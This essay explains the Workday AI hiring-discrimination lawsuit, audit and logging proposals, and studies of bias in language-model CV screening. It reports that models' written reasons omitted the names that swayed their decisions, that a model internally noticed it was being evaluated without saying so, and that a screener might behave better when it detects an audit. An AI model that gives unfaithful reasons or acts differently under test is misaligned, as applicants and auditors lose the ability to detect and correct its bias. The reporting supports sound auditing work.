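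Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening features, and that all of them rejected him. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that some rejections allegedly came within hours, and that his CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college that could have indicated his race. Three more named plaintiffs have joined him, and the case now covers race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications.

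No court has found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone. In almost four years, judges have ruled on whether applicants can sue Workday, who can join them and who must hand over data, but not on whether the tools put anyone at a disadvantage.

A run of 100 rejections is weaker evidence against the software than it sounds. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. But people's chances differ, and among those with a 3% chance per application, about one in 21 would get no offers. The rejections alone can't show whether the 3% is due to the software, the job market or the person's experience.

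### The vendor as the employer's agent

American laws against job discrimination apply mainly to employers, and Workday did not employ or refuse to employ Mobley. His first version of the case treated Workday as an employment agency. The court dismissed that version in January 2024 but let him try again, according to Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*. He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent. Because employers had handed over part of their hiring to Workday, he argued, it had to obey the same law when doing that work.

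In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let this claim go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). It dismissed the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate, leaving the claim of disparate impact.

To illustrate the theory's limits, the court said that a spreadsheet maker is not responsible if an employer uses its program to sort applicants by date of birth and then discards everyone over 40. Workday's tools allegedly do more, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Workday says its AI cannot reject anyone without the employer's participation.

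The same distinction determines who can join the age claim. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a nationwide collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations" (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Applicants qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was something other than a recommendation, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically. The collective excludes people whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had picked.

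One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" could count as a denied recommendation. Lin told the two sides to work out whether a "fair" also counts as one.

The distinction is clear in extreme cases. An employer that tells the software to reject everyone without a forklift licence is using it like a spreadsheet. If the AI gives an experienced warehouse manager a "low" because it doesn't recognise job titles from the 1990s, the fault is in Workday's product. But if the advertisement lists five programming tools that all appeared after 2020, older applicants might score worse even if the AI matched skills perfectly. Their lower scores would result from both the employer's list and the ranking Workday's AI made from it. Lin deferred the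 question of how far employers' preferences explain any disparity.

A June 2026 ruling avoids part of this difficulty. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs can also sue under California's own discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable.

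This seems the better rule for software. Workday can correct a faulty model for all its customers at once, while a single employer may never see enough applicants to notice the fault. Nothing in the ruling excuses employers, nor should it, since they decide whether to use the tool and how much to trust it.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

For the age claim, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Each of these requires different records.

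| What they must show | Records they need | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Older applicants got recommendations less often | Scores, with ages or graduation years | Employers own them, Workday stores them |
| A particular feature is responsible | Which features each employer switched on, and when | Workday |
| The feature caused the disparity | Each job's requirements and settings, the software version, and results without the feature | Partly employers, partly Workday |

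To get an order stopping the practice, the plaintiffs don't have to show that each applicant was qualified. Lin reasoned that the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications would matter later, if the court had to calculate damages. Even if the plaintiffs prove all three parts, federal age law lets an employer defend a practice that is based on a reasonable factor other than age.

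Total numbers would not be enough to establish the cause, as an invented example with two jobs shows.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Junior job | 400 of 800 recommended (50%) | 100 of 200 recommended (50%) |
| Senior job | 20 of 200 recommended (10%) | 80 of 800 recommended (10%) |
| Both jobs | 420 of 1,000 recommended (42%) | 180 of 1,000 recommended (18%) |

The tool treats the age groups identically in each job, but overall it recommends younger applicants more than twice as often, because older people mostly applied for the job where it recommends fewer applicants. Combining jobs can also hide a real disparity. Lin held that a nationwide figure can support a claim even if the effect varies between employers, since a single policy may do more harm in some places than others. That is reasonable, but an expert would still need to know which job each person applied for.

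According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court in November 2026 that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. Workday also said the expert had declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison reveals little because people join a case like this after employers turn them down, so you would expect rejections on both lists. Comparing all applicants to one employer before and after it switched the feature on would be more useful. If older people got interviews 80% as often as younger people before the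 change and 60% as often afterwards, and the jobs and applicants were similar, there would be good reason to suspect the feature.

### A loop between the vendor and its customers

In 2025 Lin expected the plaintiffs to be able to get the data. Workday stores it, and although its contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential information, they make an exception for court orders.

A year later, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the contract lets Workday release a customer's data under a court order but does not entitle it to obtain the data on demand. Beeler therefore concluded that Workday did not control the data. The plaintiffs had also demanded the data from employers, some of which had told them to ask Workday. Beeler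 encouraged everyone to cooperate.

Lin sent back one remaining question, whether Workday possessed the data simply because the data was on its servers. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the answer in July 2026 was no, because the data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from accessing freely.

Such contracts make sense because a company that stores millions of CVs for other firms should not be free to browse them, and applicants benefit from that restriction too. But the contracts also mean that the plaintiffs, who are suing one company, have to get their evidence from more than a hundred others.

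Applicants often cannot tell whether the software scored them, because they see only a careers page and later a rejection email. As the collective was forming, their lawyers wanted people to pick the employers they had applied to from a list of Workday's customers. Workday objected that publishing the list would hurt its business. HR Dive reported in August 2025 that the judge instead told Workday to give an outside administrator a list of employers that had enabled AI features, so that the administrator could check whether each person was eligible. More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday now argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them.

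Workday has tested its tools for bias, but Beeler let it keep the results secret. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not lose that protection by mentioning the tests in an "AI Fact Sheet", because it disclosed only that they existed. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias without telling a court what it found. Defenders of privilege usually argue that companies would test less if the results could be used against them. That is probably true of voluntary tests, and is an argument for making some tests compulsory.

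When Workday uses the tools to hire its own staff, it is the developer, the employer and the data holder. Beeler ordered it to produce records about its own workforce, including its EEO-1 reports, which count a company's employees by race, sex and type of job. Those reports don't include ages and cover only people who were hired. In June 2026 Lin struck the claim that Workday was liable for its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

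In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a full class action, which could cover millions of people without each having to sign up. Workday opposes this and has also asked the court to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue separately. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, each applicant will need employers' records and a statistician to pursue what may be a fairly small claim.

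### Logs, proofs and audits

Better record-keeping would have prevented much of this dispute. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose keeping records when an organisation decides to buy a system, when developers build the model, when staff use it, and when somebody later investigates its effects. The records should let a reviewer reconstruct what happened. In a hiring case, they might show that an employer switched on a feature in March without testing it, that version 7 of the model rated an applicant "low", and that a recruiter rejected her two minutes later without opening her CV.

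All of this requires vendor and employer logs that can be matched, but not an interpretable model. The logs are of little use to someone outside both companies who has no right to see them. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate for access to their scoring data and the vendor's bias tests before signing a contract. It also warns that an agency or a plaintiff may be allowed to infer a disparity if an employer hasn't kept the data that would reveal one. Without that inference, employers would be safest recording as little as possible. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have also required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years.

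Logs can be false or incomplete, and a vendor may refuse to reveal the model that produced them. Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe a way to check a decision without seeing the code. Before anyone applies, the vendor publishes a short digital fingerprint

*c* = *H*(*f*, *r*)

where *f* is the model, *r* is a random number, and *H* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The vendor can't later substitute another model without producing a different fingerprint. When the model gives an applicant with data *x* the score *y*, the vendor supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it knows some *f* and *r* that match the published *c* and for which *f*(*x*) = *y*, but reveals neither of them.

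This would have helped CK, the Austrian customer who seemed to have received an explanation of the wrong calculation. It works for opaque models as well as simple ones, although generating the proofs takes far more computing than generating the scores, especially with a large model. But it only shows that the vendor applied the rule it had committed to, so a model that marked down everyone over 40 would pass. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a vendor could also prove that its rule has another property, such as ignoring a particular input, if that property is specified in advance. For Mobley, the property would have to concern outcomes by age, so the proof would need the same missing age data.

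An outside auditor can test hiring software without real applicants' data by submitting pairs of invented CVs. The CVs in each pair are identical except for the graduation year, and the auditor counts how often only the younger applicant gets a recommendation. This directly tests whether the graduation year affects the recommendation, and the auditor doesn't need to know how the model works. But it covers only the differences the auditor thinks of, and invented CVs may not resemble those of real applicants. An auditor who depends on the vendor for access or payment also has an incentive to be less thorough.

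New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as Upstart's monitor did, but divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Like Upstart's monitor, the auditor can do this without knowing how the model works.

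The audit covers sex and race or ethnicity, but not age or disability, so even a perfect result would not have addressed Mobley's age and disability claims. The city also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the published ratio would help anyone who wanted to sue. That help may be the law's main advantage over Workday's private tests. One of Beeler's reasons for protecting those tests was that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, and a company could hardly claim that an audit it had published was confidential legal advice.

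For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. *Null Compliance* does not conclude that all the others were breaking the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether their tools are covered, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

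In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Officials had misdirected complaints and checked published audits only superficially. They have agreed to make most of the changes the comptroller recommended. Fines can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of unlawful use could cost an employer about $546,500, but so far the chance of getting caught has been low.

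An interpretable model would be most useful for working out how much of a disparity comes from Workday's model and how much from the employer's requirements, which none of these methods can fully establish. Somebody who could read the model might see that it penalises gaps in employment. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, argues that such tools can pick up signs of medical leave or recovery from illness and use them against applicants. Employers seldom record which applicants have been ill, so a comparison of recommendation rates may be impossible. An auditor who already suspected that gaps lowered scores could still test this by adding one to a CV, so reading the model would help most if nobody had thought of the possibility.

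### Fewer federal cases, more state rules

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, backed Mobley's case before the certification ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). But in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made disparate impact a low priority for federal agencies. The order did not repeal the laws, so applicants can still sue. They lose more from this change in hiring cases than they might in other areas, because the EEOC can demand records from employers during an investigation, while Mobley's lawyers have to subpoena employers and argue about who controls the data.

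Private enforcement also depends on private lawyers. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 Lin said the evidence indicated that Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". A week before an important deadline, they had asked for six more months.

The age claim could still fail on a point of law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends. If a higher court later sides with Workday, the collective could lose without anyone establishing how the software treated older people.

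Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026 Illinois has banned uses of AI in employment decisions that have a discriminatory effect. A 2024 Colorado law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026.

Connecticut addresses split responsibility most directly. Since October 2026, an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. From October 2027, employers will also have to disclose the tool's trade name, its purpose and the kinds of data it uses. Applicants would then know whose software was involved. Many members of the Workday collective apparently cannot show this.

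California's privacy regulations will require similar notices from January 2027 and let applicants ask how the software reached its result. But they apply only to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Workday says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. If so, much of its customers' screening could fall outside the rules, and applicants would again have to find out what the recruiters really did. Connecticut's law is broader and covers any output that "meaningfully alters" an employment decision.

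*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a case filed in California in January 2026, may offer applicants an easier route. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold, another hiring software company, compiled profiles and scores of applicants without proper disclosure. They are suing under the laws that govern consumer reports, such as credit files, which generally let people see the information a reporting company holds on them and dispute mistakes. If the court accepts that a hiring score is a consumer report, an applicant could demand her file without proving anything about thousands of other people.

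## Language models that screen applicants: looking inside for bias

If the plaintiffs in *Kistler* win, applicants may get to see the files that hiring software companies keep on them. If the software is a large language model, the file could contain a paragraph of reasons, because an employer can give the model a job description and a CV and ask whether to interview the candidate and why. The model's answer looks like the kind of explanation CK spent years in court trying to get.

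However, the model produces its reasons the way it produces all its text, by predicting what is likely to come next. A scorecard's points are the calculation, so listing them gives a true account of the decision. A language model calculates with billions of numbers, and nothing guarantees that its written reasons describe that calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful if it identifies every factor that caused the decision and correctly describes how those factors combined.

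Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained to reason in writing mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports unfaithful reasoning in ordinary requests without planted hints. A candidate's name on a CV could similarly influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning.

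### The same CV under two names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models for hiring bias with 111 CVs from IT workers. They gave each CV names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked a model whether to interview the candidate. Everything else in the CV stayed the same, so a consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the names and pronouns.

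Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was an explanation, several paragraphs long, of why favouring any group is unfair. When the prompt contained nothing about the employer, these instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below about two percentage points in all four open models, which anyone can download and modify.

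Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and the job's location. The CVs and the instructions against bias did not change, but the gaps returned. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. The largest gaps averaged about 12 points across the four instructions and reached 15 points with a single instruction.

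These gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity on Meta's careers page caused them, but deleting those passages made little difference. Palantir's page had a similar effect. Nobody has established why a careers page produces these gaps.

Small changes to the prompt also affected the gap. Asking the three commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning first removed it, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer that rewrites the prompt after testing its system therefore can't assume that the test results still hold.

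### What the written reasons left out

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for any mention of race or gender in the tests with significant gaps, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a mode where it reasons at length before answering. It selected Black candidates and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and changing the name and pronouns reversed its decision on 63 CVs. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

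One of the 63 CVs belonged to an IT specialist with about 20 years of mostly military experience and an engineering degree. Claude accepted the CV under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. In both assessments, it praised the candidate's experience and criticised the CV's format. It judged Williams worth interviewing "despite some format issues", but counted Baker's "outdated resume format" and government background against him. A reader of Baker's assessment alone would have had little reason to suspect bias.

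Language models can give different answers to the same request, so this pair alone doesn't prove that the name caused the rejection, and some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance. The evidence of bias is that the changes favoured the same groups across many CVs.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) reused the CVs to test seven models. They found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again mostly favouring women and candidates with names common among Black Americans, in cases where the models' reasoning rarely cited race or gender. In many other cases the reasoning did cite them, though the researchers' count included reasoning that dismissed gender as irrelevant. Written reasons can therefore sometimes reveal bias, but an employer can't take the absence of race or gender from them as evidence of fairness.

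The problem also affects lending. When Arcuschin and colleagues added a sentence about an applicant's religion to a loan application, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

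### Finding and neutralising a direction

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to change the model's internal processing. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. For example, activations for text about women tend to differ from those for text about men by similar amounts at the same positions in the list.

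To find the direction for race at a given layer, the researchers ran the model on short invented scenarios about hiring, credit and other decisions. They averaged its activations separately for scenarios about white and Black people, giving two lists of numbers, *r*₊ and *r*₋. They subtracted one list from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that always vary a lot would not dominate. They then scaled the list to a length of 1 to get the direction *u*.

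The next step is to find a neutral position on it. The dot product *r* · *u* measures how far an activation *r* lies along the direction, so the midpoint between the two groups is

*b* = ½(*r*₊ · *u* + *r*₋ · *u*)

While the model reads a real CV, the edit replaces every activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

This moves the activation to the midpoint along *u* and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits to every token at every layer.

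In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, suppose the group averages are (4, 2) and (0, −1), and both standard deviations are 1. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so *u* is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 4.4 and −0.6 along *u*, so the midpoint is 1.9. The same CV produces the activation (5, 0) with a white man's name and (1, −3) with a Black man's. The edit turns both into (3.32, −1.26), so later layers receive the same input for both. In a real model, the two activations would probably also differ in ways that *u* does not capture, and the edit would not remove those differences.

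Moving activations to zero instead of the midpoint is simpler and worked for two of the models, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### The effect on the gap and on everything else

After Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to the four open models, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from short invented scenarios but still worked on full CVs with pages of company details. Nguyen and Tan had earlier tried a related method on two smaller models. It removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

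The table shows what else the edit changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The interview rates come from the tests with realistic details.

| | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
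| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit reduced general ability only slightly in two models, but noticeably in Gemma-3 12B. It also changed interview rates, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Even if the model had a 12-point gap for both race and gender, as large as any average gap in the study, half the candidates would already have had each advantage. Extending both to everyone would have raised the overall rate by at most 12 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient for some other reason.

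An employer with 1,000 applicants would interview 135 more of them. Nobody can tell whether this would be an improvement or a waste of time, because the CVs come with no record of who would have done the job well. An MMLU score doesn't measure how well a model picks applicants. A lender can estimate how many more defaults a fairer model would cause, but this experiment has no equivalent measure of accuracy.

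### Proxies and people the edit leaves out

Removing names from CVs would be a much simpler way to stop a model from reacting to them. To test whether this would be enough, Karvonen and Marks took anonymous CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from one where most students are white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit reduced this gap to low levels too, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction for race.

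This is the best evidence that the edit does more than hide names. The colleges also differ in prestige, but an edit for race would probably not remove a preference based on prestige. It seems the models inferred race from the college and the edit neutralised that inference.

A proxy can also produce bias without any such inference. If a model marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and more women than men have them, it will reject more women even if it has no information about gender. The edit won't prevent this and swapping names won't reveal it, so an employer would have to compare results for real male and female applicants.

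Erasing too much is also a risk. Leading a society for Black engineers reveals something about a candidate's race, but it is also leadership experience. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which develops a more flexible way to erase a concept, warns that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". An attribute may be mixed up with information relevant to the task, and incomplete erasure may give people false confidence.

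The edit covered only two attributes, each with two groups. Derek Mobley's claims against Workday also concern age and disability, which Karvonen and Marks did not test. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% *less* often than others. (These are relative differences, not percentage points.)

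Wang, Shen and Thaler also compared ten of these models with their versions from before developers trained them to follow instructions and human norms. That training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. In the one model family with fully public training data, the safety examples rarely discussed the treatment of people with disabilities. Inside the model, the training shifted the representations of gender and race towards hiring by the final layer, and shifted that of disability slightly away from it. An employer that neutralised only race and gender could advertise its system as debiased while leaving the disability penalty in place.

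### Equal interviews, unequal salaries

Equal interview rates for matched CVs are a narrower measure of fairness than those in the COMPAS dispute. Meeting this standard means that an applicant's name doesn't change the decision. The model doesn't have to select the same share of real applicants from each group or make mistakes about each group equally often.

The result may also depend on what the employer asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in several male and female versions with the same education, experience and skills. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8% on average, whether prompted to answer as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. As an ordinary recruiter, for example, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for men.

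Names, titles and pronouns explain only part of this, because the male versions also used words like "decisive" where the female ones used words like "empathetic". In a smaller test, Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same adjectives. Three of four models still gave men more for the ordinary recruiter, but only one did for the senior expert. Even so, a company could pass an audit of interview rates and then use the same kind of model to offer women less.

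### What swapping names can do by itself

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a plain name-swap test on 14 models. Each model answered yes or no for 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job advertisements. In each pair, one candidate had a name common among white Americans and the other had a name common among Black Americans.

GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs amounts to a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white candidates. The models from 2024 or later either had no detectable gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no detectable gap for race or gender. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found no significant differences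 by race or gender in the models it tested.

These results suggest that the gaps Karvonen and Marks found are not inevitable in language models. But Gao and colleagues used one fixed prompt, which named the company without describing its culture. Models also looked fair in Karvonen and Marks's simple test, so an auditor should test models with the employer's own prompt, and test again whenever the prompt or the model changes.

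Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair. Favouring Black applicants might offset discrimination elsewhere. In the field experiments that Wang, Shen and Thaler use for comparison, human employers gave equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses. But an employer that wants to correct for this should decide to do so openly, rather than do it by accident because somebody pasted a careers page into a prompt.

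Karvonen and Marks used name swaps both to discover the bias and to check that the edit had worked. They used interpretability only to make the edit. Anyone who can submit CVs can run a name swap, but the edit requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that rents a model over the internet would have to ask the developer to make it.

Outside tests can find some factors that nobody had listed, which Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped explanations would do. Arcuschin and colleagues had one language model read a sample of 30 CVs and suggest what might influence a decision, then automatically added or removed each factor. For example, they found that one model was 4 percentage points more likely to interview candidates who spoke Spanish. Speaking Spanish may be a good reason to interview someone for some jobs, so a person still has to judge whether the preference is justified.

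### What Todd Baker could do

If the employer sends Baker the model's reasons, he will probably update the format of his CV, even though the format may have had nothing to do with the rejection. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to describe the procedure it had "actually applied". Reasons like these probably would not qualify, since nobody knows whether the model based its decision on them.

The internal edit wouldn't solve this problem. It might stop his name from counting against him, but if the edited model still rejected him, he would get another fluent paragraph and have no better way to check it. The employer could tell him it had neutralised race and gender, but this would give him no grounds to challenge any other mistake.

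He would learn more if he could resubmit his CV under other names. Suppose the model accepts it 6 times out of 20 as Todd Baker and 14 times out of 20 as Tamika Williams. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 40 tests. He should also try other white men's names, because models sometimes react to changes that have nothing to do with race or gender. If "Greg Baker" does as well as Tamika Williams, the model may be erratic rather than biased by race or gender.

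A human reviewer is unlikely to do this for him unprompted. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with recommendations from a simulated AI system that favored some races. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### How far the tools can be relied on

The direction that researchers label "race" depends on the examples they use to find it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses such directions to audit a model rather than repair it, strengthening or weakening them in small steps to see whether the decision changes. Its race direction comes from texts in African American and mainstream white English, so a change in the decision may be a reaction to dialect. An employer would want to know about that, but it is different from a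 reaction to an applicant's name.

Newer tools translate activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the text must contain much of the activation's information. The descriptions can reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender. However, the training explicitly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

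A description that mentions a candidate's gender also wouldn't prove discrimination. Almost any model given the word "Mrs" will encode that the candidate is a woman, but the employer needs to know whether this changed the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined models' internals to try to predict which apparently fair models would become biased in realistic tests. Models with more internal features related to race and gender seemed to develop larger gaps between groups, but the sample was small, and an attempt to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

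Anthropic, which develops Claude and employs Marks, has lowered its ambitions for a complete account of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

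One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute similarly says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

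These assessments mostly concern dangerous behaviour by advanced models. Checking whether a name affects a hiring decision is easier, because an employer can submit the same CV under different names and compare the results without relying on a tool that examines the model's internals.

Examining a model's internals could still matter if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't write this down. If a screening model recognised pairs of invented CVs as an audit, it might treat them more equally than real applications, and counting its decisions in the audit would not reveal the difference. Nobody has shown that this happens in hiring, but an auditor could reduce the risk by changing the names on real applications and submitting them through the employer's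 normal system.
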